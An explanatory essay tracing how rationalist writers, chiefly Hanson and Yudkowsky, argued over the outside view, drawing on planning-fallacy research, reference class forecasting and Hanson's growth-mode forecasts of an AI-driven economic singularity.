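# How rationalists moved from embracing the outside view to distrusting it

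## What the inside view and the outside view are

Taking the outside view means predicting how a case will turn out from how similar cases turned out, setting aside the details of the present one. Taking the inside view means predicting from those details, including the plan, its parts and how they work. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s, largely to explain why people expect their own projects to go better than similar projects have gone, an error they named the planning fallacy.

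The rationalists are the community of writers and readers that formed around two blogs, Overcoming Bias (from 2006) and LessWrong (from 2009). The early authors who matter most here are Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and its dangers. The community wanted to learn the common errors of human judgment and correct for them, so it naturally took up Kahneman's work on planning.

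### The curriculum team

Kahneman's favourite example of the planning fallacy comes from his own experience. In the 1970s he persuaded the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making, and put together a team to write the textbook. It included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, a dean of education and expert in curriculum development. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls that the guesses ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years.

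He next asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's, recalled that about 40% of such teams had never finished and that the rest had taken between seven and ten years. When Kahneman asked how this team compared with those, Fox put it slightly below average. The group talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. It finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had left the team and the country, and the book was never used.

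The teams Fox remembered were a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. The 40% was a base rate, how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. Fox already knew both facts but had not connected them to his own project.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke," so he doesn't treat the eight years as proof of the outside view. He argues for it on the general grounds that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. He thinks a forecaster should start from the base rate and then adjust for the details of the case. Someone who has to guess the height of a woman from New York, knowing nothing else, should say the average for women in the city. If they learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, they should guess higher.

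The details misled the team because its members extrapolated from the chapters they had already written, which were easier than the rest and were written when enthusiasm was highest. They also could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that would delay the work. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the general mistake with a building that opens on time only if no delivery comes late, no workers strike and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each leave about a 40% chance that at least one happens, and people picturing a plan do not sense this combined risk. Adding a few months for safety rarely helps enough, because the new estimate stays close to the original.

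### Correcting a guess

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) turned the idea into a five-step procedure in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that they published in 1979. They meant the procedure for an expert working with an analyst, and they wanted to keep the expert's hunch because they thought hunches contained useful information in a distorted form.

The expert begins by choosing a reference class whose outcomes are known or can be estimated. The second step is to describe those outcomes, giving their average and how widely they vary. Only then does the expert make an intuitive guess about the case at hand. The fourth step asks how well guesses of this kind predict outcomes, and expresses the answer as a correlation, r, between 0 (the guesses are worthless) and 1 (they are perfect). The last step moves the guess toward the class average by the amount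 that r dictates:

estimate = class average + r × (intuitive guess − class average)

Few people know their own r, so the report offers a way to estimate it. A publisher can ask how often they would correctly pick which of two manuscripts will sell more copies. If the share of correct picks is p, then r is roughly 2p − 1, so a publisher who picks correctly 80% of the time has an r of about 0.6. Suppose this publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, and novels of its type sell 4,000 on average. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

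The same arithmetic applies to a project like the curriculum. With a reference class average of 8 years, an intuitive guess of 2 years and an r of 0.2, which corresponds to ranking two projects correctly 60% of the time, the corrected estimate is 8 + 0.2 × (2 − 8) = 6.8 years. With an r of 0 the forecaster should say 8 years, and with an r of 1 the original 2 years would stand. The estimate therefore depends heavily on r, and at 0.6 it drops to 4.4 years. Kahneman and Tversky warned that experts tend to set r too high, because they remember their striking successes and because outcomes look predictable afterwards. The calculation also leaves out the 40% of teams that never finished, since the 8-year average covers only those that did.

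Kahneman and Tversky applied the same reasoning to how sure a forecaster should be. When people give a range that they are 98% certain contains the true value, the value should fall outside it 2% of the time, but in the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, it typically did so more than 25% of the time. Their remedy is to take the range of outcomes in the reference class and multiply its width by the square root of 1 − r². An r of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%, which many of their students found hard to believe. An r of 0.2 narrows it by 2%, so a team whose predictions are that weak should be nearly as uncertain as if it knew only the record of other teams.

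The argument for the procedure is statistical and hard to fault where its assumptions hold, but it does not show that people can use the procedure well. Kahneman and Tversky said they had some experience applying it but that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

### Experiments on planners

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, looked for the error in ordinary life. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis, and asked each for their best estimate of when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their own estimate. The students had also estimated when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by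 then.

Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. They had a good idea of how long their thesis would take compared with others, but were wrong about how long theses would take overall.

A second study covered everyday jobs, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and found the same pattern. Students expected to complete school projects in 5.8 days and took 10.7. On average they were 74% certain of finishing by the dates they predicted, but 37% of the projects were finished on time. Telling some students beforehand that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which counts against the idea that they were only trying to look efficient. In a third study, students thought aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of what they said was about their plans for the task, and 7% was about past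 experience.

The fourth study tests the outside view as a cure. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and split them into three groups. Students in the control group predicted when they would finish. Those in the second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. Before predicting, those in the third group did the same, then worked out the date on which they would finish if they behaved as usual and wrote a plausible story in which that happened.

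| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by own date | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% | 2.0 days |
| Connected the past to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% | 1.9 days |

Remembering past projects had little effect by itself. Students wrote down that they usually finished about a day before the deadline and then predicted an early finish anyway. Connecting those memories to the current project removed the optimism but did not make the forecasts more accurate. As the last column shows, the third group's errors were as large as the other groups', but they fell on both sides of the truth. This helps people who budget for many projects together much more than people who want to forecast a single one.

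A student in this study who had forecast only from their own record of finishing a day before the deadline would have been too pessimistic, since the students finished the tutorial some three to five days early. In a fifth study, strangers who predicted when these students would finish made more use of past behaviour and overestimated the time. The results are therefore stronger evidence for taking the record into account than for relying on it alone.

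The Christmas shopping experiment comes from later work by Buehler's group, and Yudkowsky's post *Planning Fallacy* made it familiar to rationalists. Some participants described in detail where, when and how they would shop, and on average they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others just gave a date, which averaged four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so planning in detail changed the forecast but not when people finished. Yudkowsky also reports a study in which Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline, finished one day before it, and said that one day before was when they usually finished. In that case, unlike the tutorial, the students' past record matched the outcome exactly.

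Researchers outside Buehler's laboratory have also found the underestimation. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, cites findings from personal, academic and work-related tasks, including studies by Byram in 1997 and by Kruger and Evans in 2004. Because these studies extend the result to new tasks, they are weaker evidence than a large exact replication, but they make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to Waterloo undergraduates. It is less settled how much the outside view improves on a plain guess, and the fourth study is still a reason for caution about that.

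### Public works

Large construction projects tend to finish late and over budget. Planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 for $102 million. Bent Flyvbjerg, who researches such projects, collected their outcomes in a database and used it to adjust the forecasts for new ones. This method, called reference class forecasting, involves choosing a class of projects and placing the new project within the distribution of their outcomes. According to *The outside view*, a chapter on Jason Collins's website, forecasters typically overestimate the demand for rail projects by 51%. The chapter lists the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail as projects whose planners have used Flyvbjerg's reference class to adjust their estimates.

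Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of all past rail lines exceeded their budgets by 40% or more, and one in five exceeded them by 70% or more. A government willing to accept an even chance of overspending would add 40% to the planners' figure, and one that wanted to reduce the chance to one in five would add 70%. Neither adjustment requires predicting what will go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky had pointed out that working in percentages also helps because, although a tunnel and a tram line cost very different sums, the percentage overrun depends on how realistic the planning was and can be compared across projects.

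Public works differ from student essays in that the people who promote a big project may understate its cost on purpose to win approval, as Buehler and colleagues noted. Adjusting estimates based on the record of past projects corrects for this as well as for honest optimism, as long as promoters keep understating costs by as much as before. If they learn that officials will add 40% to whatever they submit, they may submit lower figures, and the adjustment will then be too small.

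The method's accuracy is open to the same doubt as the tutorial experiment. A uniform addition cancels the average error over many projects, but it cannot distinguish projects that will go smoothly from those that will go wrong, so single forecasts can miss by as much as before. The Edinburgh tram opened in 2014, years late and far over budget. One failure cannot refute a method that gives probabilities, but it does show how little protection the method gives when a project lands in the far tail of its class, or when the class understated the risk to begin with.

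### Exceptional cases and rival classes

The strongest early statement in favour of the outside view is Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. They argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past when they judge their plans. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Beware the Inside View*, they wrote that it "should be obvious" that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when a forecaster uses both methods with equal intelligence and skill.

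They also offered some evidence. People who say they are 99% sure of an answer are right only about 80% of the time, but their overconfidence disappears when they are asked afterwards how many questions they got right. Judging one answer at a time is an inside view, and judging the whole set is an outside one. The demonstration is neat, but it concerns quiz-like questions with known answers, where nobody has to choose which past cases are relevant.

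Kahneman and Lovallo noted a limitation that later became important. They called the outside view a conservative approach that "will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events" but does well with common ones. Kahneman and Tversky had considered the same objection in 1977, when they imagined an expert complaining that corrected forecasts always stay close to the average and almost never predict anything unprecedented. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. If one book in a hundred is a huge success, an editor who predicts ten huge successes per hundred manuscripts may catch the real one, but the other nine predictions will be false alarms.

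That reply is convincing for a publisher, who loses money on every false alarm. But Kahneman and Tversky claimed it only for "most situations", and it is weaker when missing the exceptional case would do far more harm than a string of false alarms. A forecaster can reduce the problem by reporting the whole distribution instead of a single number, so that a rare outcome keeps a probability based on its past frequency. This does not help with an outcome that has never occurred in the reference class.

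Some questions may not have a usable reference class. Kahneman and Tversky described many prediction problems as essentially unique, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. They thought the expert had to rely on the particulars in these cases. But they also thought that forecasters give up on finding a class too soon. For example, an expert predicting England's future share of the market in a new transport technology can look at England's share in other advanced technologies and ask how this one is likely to compare.

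Far more often the forecaster has too many classes. Kahneman and Tversky's publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, with others on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. The widest class has the most data but resembles the book least. The author's own earlier books resemble it most, but they are few, and the new one may fall outside their range. Kahneman's project could likewise be classed as a curriculum project, a book written by a group of academics, or a job for a government ministry. Fox happened to remember curriculum projects. The other two classes might not have given the same estimate of seven to ten years.

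Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have discussed it since the nineteenth century. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it as a case belonging to two classes, neither of which contains the other, where the outcome occurs at different rates in the two. Their example is a rodeo where 99% of the crowd got in without paying. Alfred, who is in the crowd, is both a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. Among the Canadians, 33% did not pay, and among the former Scouts, 10% did not. It would be sensible to look at Canadian former Scouts, but Alfred is the only one. Each added detail makes the class more like him but smaller, until it holds nobody else.

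A theory of how the world works can help a forecaster choose between reference classes by identifying which features affect the outcome. That brings the inside view back in, since the forecaster needs an account of causes before using the record of past cases. Roth and Tolbert add that the theory itself must be checked against data, and the data may not be enough to choose between two theories that predict equally well.

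Their own result is more encouraging, but it applies only to forecasts made in bulk. Suppose two models predict the chance of death for thousands of insurance customers, and they disagree sharply about a large group of them. That group is a reference class. The insurer can wait, count the deaths and see which model's average was off, because two clearly different averages cannot both match the count. The insurer then corrects that model and repeats the check until the two rarely disagree. The method needs many cases of the same kind with known outcomes, which insurers have and which forecasting tournaments (contests in predicting large numbers of events) can provide. For a single event with no close precedent, two forecasters who use different reference classes have no such count to settle their disagreement before the event happens.

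## Hanson and Yudkowsky's first exchanges on the outside view, 2005 to 2007

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about the outside view on extropy-chat a year before Overcoming Bias existed. This was the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, whose members hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and abilities. Hanson (2005) opened the thread, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, on 11 October by posting part of a book review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. They warned that people who take the inside view get caught up in scenarios, which makes it easy to win support for "far-out predictions".

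Hanson thought the lesson for futurists was obvious. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how a particular innovation will come about instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. This goes well beyond what psychologists had tested. The planners they studied were optimistic about their own work, whereas a futurist mostly predicts what other people will do. When strangers predicted other people's work in Buehler's fifth study, they erred toward pessimism.

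### Yudkowsky's refusal

Yudkowsky replied that evening that the method could not be used for AI at all. He argued that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, like rolls of a single die, where every roll has the same chances and no roll affects another. He saw no past situations similar enough to the arrival of AI. He considered comparisons with the past to be only analogies, which people tend to pick after deciding what the answer should be. He concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, and that anyone who tries to put a number on the date is "screwed".

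*Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (Finney, 1997) quotes Yudkowsky giving 2008 as the most probable year for the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world. Yudkowsky had reasoned that people expected it in 2035 when they made estimates in 1980, and in 2020 when they made them in 1995. If the expected date moves a year earlier each year, it meets the current date about halfway between 1980 and 2035. Hal Finney, a regular on these lists, doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035, and answered that the Singularity always seems to stay 20 to 30 years away.

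In *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, a message to another mailing list, Yudkowsky (2006) says that he only learned of the research on heuristics and biases in 2003 and then had to throw out all his earlier futurism. So he was refusing to give dates partly because of the same body of research that Hanson was quoting at him.

Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such condition on the data, "and for good reason", since there are many ways to make useful comparisons without it. He then proposed a reference class for AI consisting of events that someone had predicted while saying that nothing else was similar to them. A researcher could collect such predictions, count how many came true, and record how long the events took. Hanson thought this would give a useful estimate even to someone who knew nothing else about the event. The researcher could then add other characteristics of the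 predictions through multiple regression, which estimates how much each of several features matters.

Hanson was right about the condition. The curriculum teams that Fox remembered were not identical, and Kahneman and Tversky were willing to forecast England's share of a new transport market from its share of other technologies. An outside view weakens gradually as its cases depart from the ideal. If one recession delays ten building projects, they count as fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence, and the forecaster should be less sure of the average. If the new case differs from the old ones in something that affects the outcome, the forecast will be off. This second problem is the serious one for AI, because the forecaster has no good way to tell how far off the forecast is.

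Max More, the chairman of the Extropy Institute, supported Hanson the next morning in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (More 2005), where he posted his summary of a 2004 article. In the summary, he called reference class forecasting especially valuable for projects that a company has never attempted. The American Planning Association also recommended the method for non-routine projects in 2005, in a statement that *From Nobel Prize to project management* reproduces. But a company entering a new market can look at other companies that have done so, and planners of an unusual bridge can look at other bridges. Neither recommendation covers an event that has never happened to anyone.

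### When a late choice of class biases the answer

In his second message, Yudkowsky (2005) focused less on identical cases and more on how people find a reference class. He agreed that the outside view had worked for Kahneman's textbook, and said it worked because the class was obvious. He defined taking an outside view as checking a statistical paper or asking an expert to find out what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". Doing this is quick and leaves few chances for error.

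Yudkowsky argued that when forecasters have to search for a reference class, they already know the question and perhaps have a preferred answer, and these will influence which class seems relevant and which cases seem to belong in it. He thought Hanson had picked his class with a good idea of what the data would show. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N, as Hanson's does. There was also no existing list of instances, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the successes or the failures, depending on their thesis. Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a class obvious, because each criterion would give people something new to bend in their own favour.

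Part of this is too strong, because every forecaster has a question before looking for a reference class. Kahneman did too, and he asked Fox about other curriculum teams only after his whole team had written down its guesses. Asking late did no harm because Kahneman didn't know how those teams had fared. The order matters when the person choosing the class can roughly predict what result each class will give, wants one of those results, and has more than one plausible class to choose from. All three conditions held in the argument about AI, and they would have held equally if Yudkowsky had chosen the class.

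Even honest researchers can get very different success rates when they compile the cases from memory. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have made 200 predictions of events they called unlike anything else, and 20 came true, a rate of 10%. A sympathetic researcher who remembers half of the successes but only a fifth of the failures would count 10 successes among 46 cases, or about 22%. A sceptical one who remembers a fifth of the successes and half of the failures would count 4 among 94, or about 4%.

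Their answers differ by a factor of five, which is a good reason to distrust either one as a measurement. But someone who was 90% confident that such a prediction would come true should still become much less confident after seeing either answer. A biased count can therefore reveal extreme overconfidence, but it can't settle a disagreement between someone who says 5% and someone who says 20%. A researcher can reduce the bias by writing down the counting rule before looking at outcomes, or by having someone who doesn't care about the result do the counting.

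### The class of events said to be unlike any other

Hanson's class is less arbitrary than the alternatives Yudkowsky offered, because Hanson took its defining feature from Yudkowsky's own argument that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI to be a guide. Other people have said the same of other events, and it is fair to ask how often they were right. People whose names end in N share no comparable claim. Hanson presumably expected that they were rarely right, but that alone doesn't make the question improper.

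The figure would measure how reliable people are when they announce something unprecedented, which helps in judging a stranger's announcement. It would be a weaker guide for someone who had examined the reasons for expecting this particular event, and Hanson allowed for that when he described the estimate as useful "even if we had no other info". It is also hard to decide which predictions to count. People find precedents for an event once it has happened, so a researcher working backwards might leave out the successes because they no longer look unique.

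Hanson's regression partly resolves the problem of Yudkowsky's rival classes. A researcher could include both whether a prediction is about a unique event and whether it is about technology, and estimate from the data how much each feature matters, instead of choosing one class. With enough cases, the regression would show that the last letter of the forecaster's name doesn't matter. But every added feature leaves fewer cases per combination, the same problem that left Roth and Tolbert's Alfred alone in his class, and someone still has to decide which features to record.

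Nobody in the exchange produced any data. Years later, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, did something close to what Hanson had proposed, for AI alone. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions about AI and built a database that included 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* analyzes that database. The predicted dates were wildly inconsistent, and those from experts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The analysis also found evidence for the saying that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is similar to a remark Finney made in 1997.

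The collection shows that a researcher can compile a record of predictions and learn from it, as Hanson had said. Its evidence about the forecasters fits Yudkowsky's warning that putting a number on the date was hopeless. The collection cannot supply Hanson's fraction of predictions that come true, however, because none had come true when Wang and Potter compiled them. A record with no successes does not show whether the event is late or will never happen.

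### No agreement

In his last long reply, Hanson quoted a passage from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that seemed to count against Yudkowsky's position. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that people normally treat important problems as unique "even when information that could support an outside view is available", and that ignoring a problem's unique features can look irresponsible. The passage is a reason to be more skeptical when someone says a case is special, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky claimed that no such information existed for AI.

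Hanson also insisted that statistical analysis is possible for any set of data. The analyst picks a family of models, assigns a prior (how probable each model seems before seeing the data) and calculates. He agreed that leaving out data *because* of which way they would push the result may bias it, but he warned against rejecting a good method because it isn't perfect. He argued that the inside view fails so often that even a rough outside view usually helps a forecaster a lot. As evidence he pointed to simple linear models, which add up a few weighted measurements and often predict better than a human judge.

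These points are weakest where Yudkowsky pressed his objection, on problems with few relevant past cases. The calculation can always be done, but for such problems the result mostly reflects the choice of models and the prior, which the analyst has to base on some understanding of the problem. Simple formulas are well regarded because of their results on things like students' grades and medical diagnoses, where researchers could check them against hundreds of outcomes. Those results are strong evidence against trusting intuition in repeated cases, but much weaker evidence against trusting it when something happens for the first time.

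In *The Proactionary Principle*, Finney (2005) looked back on the thread in November and wrote that he had seen no consensus. He accepted that forecasting by scenarios is unreliable but wasn't sure anything better existed for predicting the effects of new technology. He wanted research that compared forecasting methods, including "idea futures", markets in which people bet on future events.

Yudkowsky answered "Correct" to the point about scenarios. He added that people often do a careful risk analysis to protect themselves from anxiety or blame, and that anyone can produce one, because all it takes is to "quantify your ignorance". So at this stage he distrusted both the inside view and the outside view for predicting when AI would arrive.

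He still held that view in May 2006, when he wrote that building an AI would be easier than getting people to stop predicting when it would arrive. In the same message, he discussed *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts the future of technology in great detail. Yudkowsky's main criticism was that the book contains too many details to be true. Each added detail makes a forecast less probable, but people tend to judge it more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than a second group gave to a break for any reason.

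Yudkowsky argued that someone is more likely to create AI by any method than by reverse-engineering the human brain. He thought the general prediction likely and the detailed one unlikely. He admitted that this criticism was incomplete, since it would also apply to a detailed physics textbook, and that he ought to pick a particular claim in the book he was criticizing and show that it was wrong. Some detailed causal accounts are well supported, so the number of details alone can't discredit one.

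### Two posts on Overcoming Bias

Hanson returned to the subject in July 2007 in *Beware the Inside View*. He had spent the Fourth of July on a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he felt sure that he had tried a piece in every possible place, and he was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing or had come from another puzzle. A relative had already done the puzzle and the box was open, so this was possible. But so many faulty pieces seemed unlikely, and he set his impression aside. In the end one piece was missing and none were extra. Learning to program had taught him the same lesson, because whenever he suspected the compiler or the hardware, the mistake was almost always his own.

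From this he concluded that most ways to overcome bias, "perhaps all", consist in letting an outside view overrule an inside one. The examples support a narrower claim, because both would pass the test that Yudkowsky had set in 2005. Programmers know from long experience that compilers are rarely at fault, and a finished puzzle shows whether the pieces were there. The conjunction fallacy is a counterexample to the broad claim, since people correct it without any record of past cases, by noticing that an invasion plus a diplomatic break can't be likelier than the break alone. Hanson's claim holds only if "outside view" means any general consideration that overrules a particular impression.

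In the comments, Hanson agreed that the inside view should add information for anyone who can resist relying on it too much. Another reader said that a student who thinks all the English professors are talking nonsense has usually misunderstood them, and asked whether the student should therefore take apparently ridiculous postmodernist writing more seriously. Hanson replied only that he had found valuable insights in such writing. He had ended the post by asking which outside views are valid, the question he and Yudkowsky had failed to settle.

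Yudkowsky published *Planning Fallacy* on 17 September 2007. He lists some notorious delays, such as the Denver airport opening 16 months late, and then describes an experiment in which Buehler and colleagues asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. Only 13%, 19% and 45% finished by those dates. He also cites a finding that people's "best guess" forecasts are indistinguishable from their hoped-for best case.

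Yudkowsky advises asking how long broadly similar projects have taken, "without considering any of the special properties of this project", or better still, asking an experienced outsider. He warns that the answer will sound far too long and seem to ignore the reasons this project should go faster, but tells the reader to accept it anyway. This advice is stricter than Kahneman and Tversky's, since it amounts to setting r to 0 in their formula. It is also more confident than the tutorial experiment justifies, because that experiment showed no gain in accuracy.

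One reader of the post described a method that keeps more of the planner's knowledge. Some programmers estimate each task in "ideal days", assuming nothing goes wrong, and then multiply by the ratio of actual to ideal days in their recent work. This suits people like Buehler's thesis students, whose estimates were too low but in roughly the right order. Multiplying every student's estimate by about 1.6 would have made the average forecast match the average result, but knowing that figure beforehand would have required a record of earlier theses.

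The post became part of what newcomers to the community learned. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Planning Fallacy*, reposted it for discussion in a series of Yudkowsky's old essays, and LessWrong writers were still linking to it in August 2026. The *Planning Fallacy* page on the community's wiki advises, "When possible, take the outside view."

Yudkowsky gave this advice almost two years after he had told Hanson that no outside view of AI's arrival existed, so his later arguments against using the method for AI did not reverse an earlier view. In 2005 he had granted that it worked for Kahneman's textbook, and in 2007 he limited it to projects that resemble earlier ones and said it wouldn't work for "messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport".

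Yudkowsky loosened his wording between 2005, when the past cases had to be "pretty much the same thing", and 2007, when "broadly similar" was enough. He didn't mention AI in the 2007 post or say how similar the cases had to be, and he didn't try to set that boundary until June 2008, in *The Outside View's Domain*. Readers who knew the post but not the old mailing list had learned to be suspicious of anyone who claimed special reasons why the record of similar cases didn't apply, and they could easily turn that suspicion on Yudkowsky's own claims about AI.

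## Forecasting the Singularity from past growth: the 2008 debate

Hanson's next attempt at an outside view of AI was quantitative. In 2005 he had proposed a reference class of events that people called unlike any other, but nobody had collected the cases. In June 2008 he instead used the few past occasions when growth had suddenly become much faster. He called each of these jumps a singularity, whatever its cause, and forecast what the next one would look like if it resembled the others. He presented the forecast on Overcoming Bias and in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

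### Four eras of growth

Hanson described each era by its doubling time. The world economy, he wrote, now doubles about every 15 years. For most of the 7,000 years before the Industrial Revolution, it doubled about every 900 years. Before farming, the number of human hunters rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, doubling about every quarter of a million years. Earlier still, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The growth rate stayed roughly steady within each era, and the switch to the next era took less time than one doubling at the old rate.

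Hanson left fire, writing and computers out of this history because he thought they had not changed the rate of growth. An economy has so many interacting parts that even a large gain in one adds little to the whole. He reasoned that only something that affects every part at once could raise the rate. About two-thirds of income in rich countries pays for labour, so he looked to machines that could do most human mental work. He thought the best chance of building them within a century was whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer.

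This part of his case is an inside view. Hanson compared how quickly factories can make computers with how long it takes to raise and educate a worker, and concluded that an economy staffed by machines would grow far faster. He used the past jumps to estimate the size of the next one and economic theory to explain what could cause it. He needed both because a handful of past jumps would be a weak reason to expect output to double every few weeks if nobody could explain how that might happen.

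Hanson wrote that if the next jump resembled the last two, growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times and the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". If it came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal. To estimate the date, he counted doublings. The economy doubled nine times under hunting and seven under farming, and it had already doubled ten times under industry, so the next jump looked overdue. But animal brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era also lasted 16 doublings, the jump would come around 2075.

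### Where the short doubling time came from

The article's range of a week to a month does not follow from its other figures. Fifteen years is about 5,480 days, which gives three months when divided by 60 and three weeks when divided by 250. Hanson had given an even shorter estimate, seven to sixteen days, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Finney (2004) reposted on extropy-chat. The calculation behind these numbers is in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper that Hanson (1998) revised in 2000.

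In that paper Hanson fitted two formulas to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years. The simpler one adds up several quantities that each grow at a constant rate. Matching the data took four quantities, and Hanson had trouble interpreting one of them, which doubled every 58 years and became the largest around 1730. That quantity seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

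His other formula blends an old mode of growth, x, with a new one, y:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. A large a makes the economy switch sharply to the faster mode, and an a near 0 makes it switch slowly. In Hanson's best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. By this fit, the Industrial Revolution was still under way. The 15-year doubling time was that of a mixture of an old, slow economy and a new one that doubled every 6.3 years, and the new one would not overtake the old until 2020.

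The table below shows what would happen if one of the past speed-ups repeated. For example, the hunter population grew about 148 times as fast as brains did, and 15 years divided by 148 is about five weeks.

| Mode of growth | Doubling time, simple sum | Next doubling time if this speed-up repeats | Doubling time, blended formula | Next doubling time if this speed-up repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
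| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 34 million years | – |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 5 weeks | 224,000 years | 2.1 weeks |
| Farmers | 860 years | 3 weeks | 909 years | 1.3 weeks |
| Unexplained, from 1730 | 58 years | 1 year | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 4 years | 6.3 years | 2.3 weeks |

Starting from today's 15-year doubling time and repeating the speed-ups that came with hunting and farming therefore gives three to five weeks. The estimate of a week or two starts from the six-year doubling time that Hanson expected industry to reach. The range in the IEEE Spectrum article also fits a six-year base, since six years divided by 250 and by 60 gives 9 and 37 days. But the speed-up of 60 comes from dividing 900 years by 15, so the published range appears to mix the two doubling times. If industry doubles every six years, it sped up growth about 150 times, and the range shrinks to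 between 9 and 15 days.

Hanson preferred the blended formula and called its result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". Much of the precision comes from the choice of formula. In a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he had put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The blended formula removes the 58-year mode, and with it the two mild speed-ups that had made that range so wide.

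Hanson also tested both formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century, the one forecast he could check. World output actually grew 37-fold. The simple sum would have forecast a 35-fold increase. The blended formula, which he preferred, would have forecast only 22-fold, mainly because it would have put the crossover to industry at 2060. The estimate of industry's eventual doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, and Hanson fairly concluded that growth rates were easier to estimate than dates.

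There are also reasons to doubt the data. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so for most of the period the estimates start from population and assume that people lived near subsistence. The forecast of the next speed-up rests on three past ones, and in one of those, what was growing changed from brains to people. Hanson acknowledged such doubts about the oldest eras, and in the abstract of a later version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another jump within a century.

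Growth may instead have kept accelerating, without separate modes. *A note on historical economic growth* leaves both possibilities open and treats Hanson's paper as the main attempt to develop the view that there were distinct modes. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has published work on continuous acceleration, a tradition that goes back to a 1960 analysis of population. It credits Hanson as the first to study output over so long a span. When Hanson fitted the simplest continuously accelerating curve to his data, it reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by an average of 10%, compared with 1.8% for the simple sum.

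Finney raised a different problem when he reposted the essay. He asked how a jump caused by computers could fit with Hanson's argument that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies. Finney was referring to *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), in which Hanson reasoned from the supply and demand for investment and estimated that fast growth was about a century and a half away. Hanson's causal model and his outside view therefore gave dates many decades apart.

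### Plato takes the outside view

Yudkowsky answered almost at once, in *The Outside View's Domain*, with a parody of Plato. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that waking and sleep come from each other, so the living must likewise come from the dead, and souls must survive in Hades. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato, who has read Kahneman, makes the argument himself. When his opponent Phaecrinon objects that death is not much like sleep, Plato accuses him of pleading a special case, like software managers who explain why their own project will finish on time.

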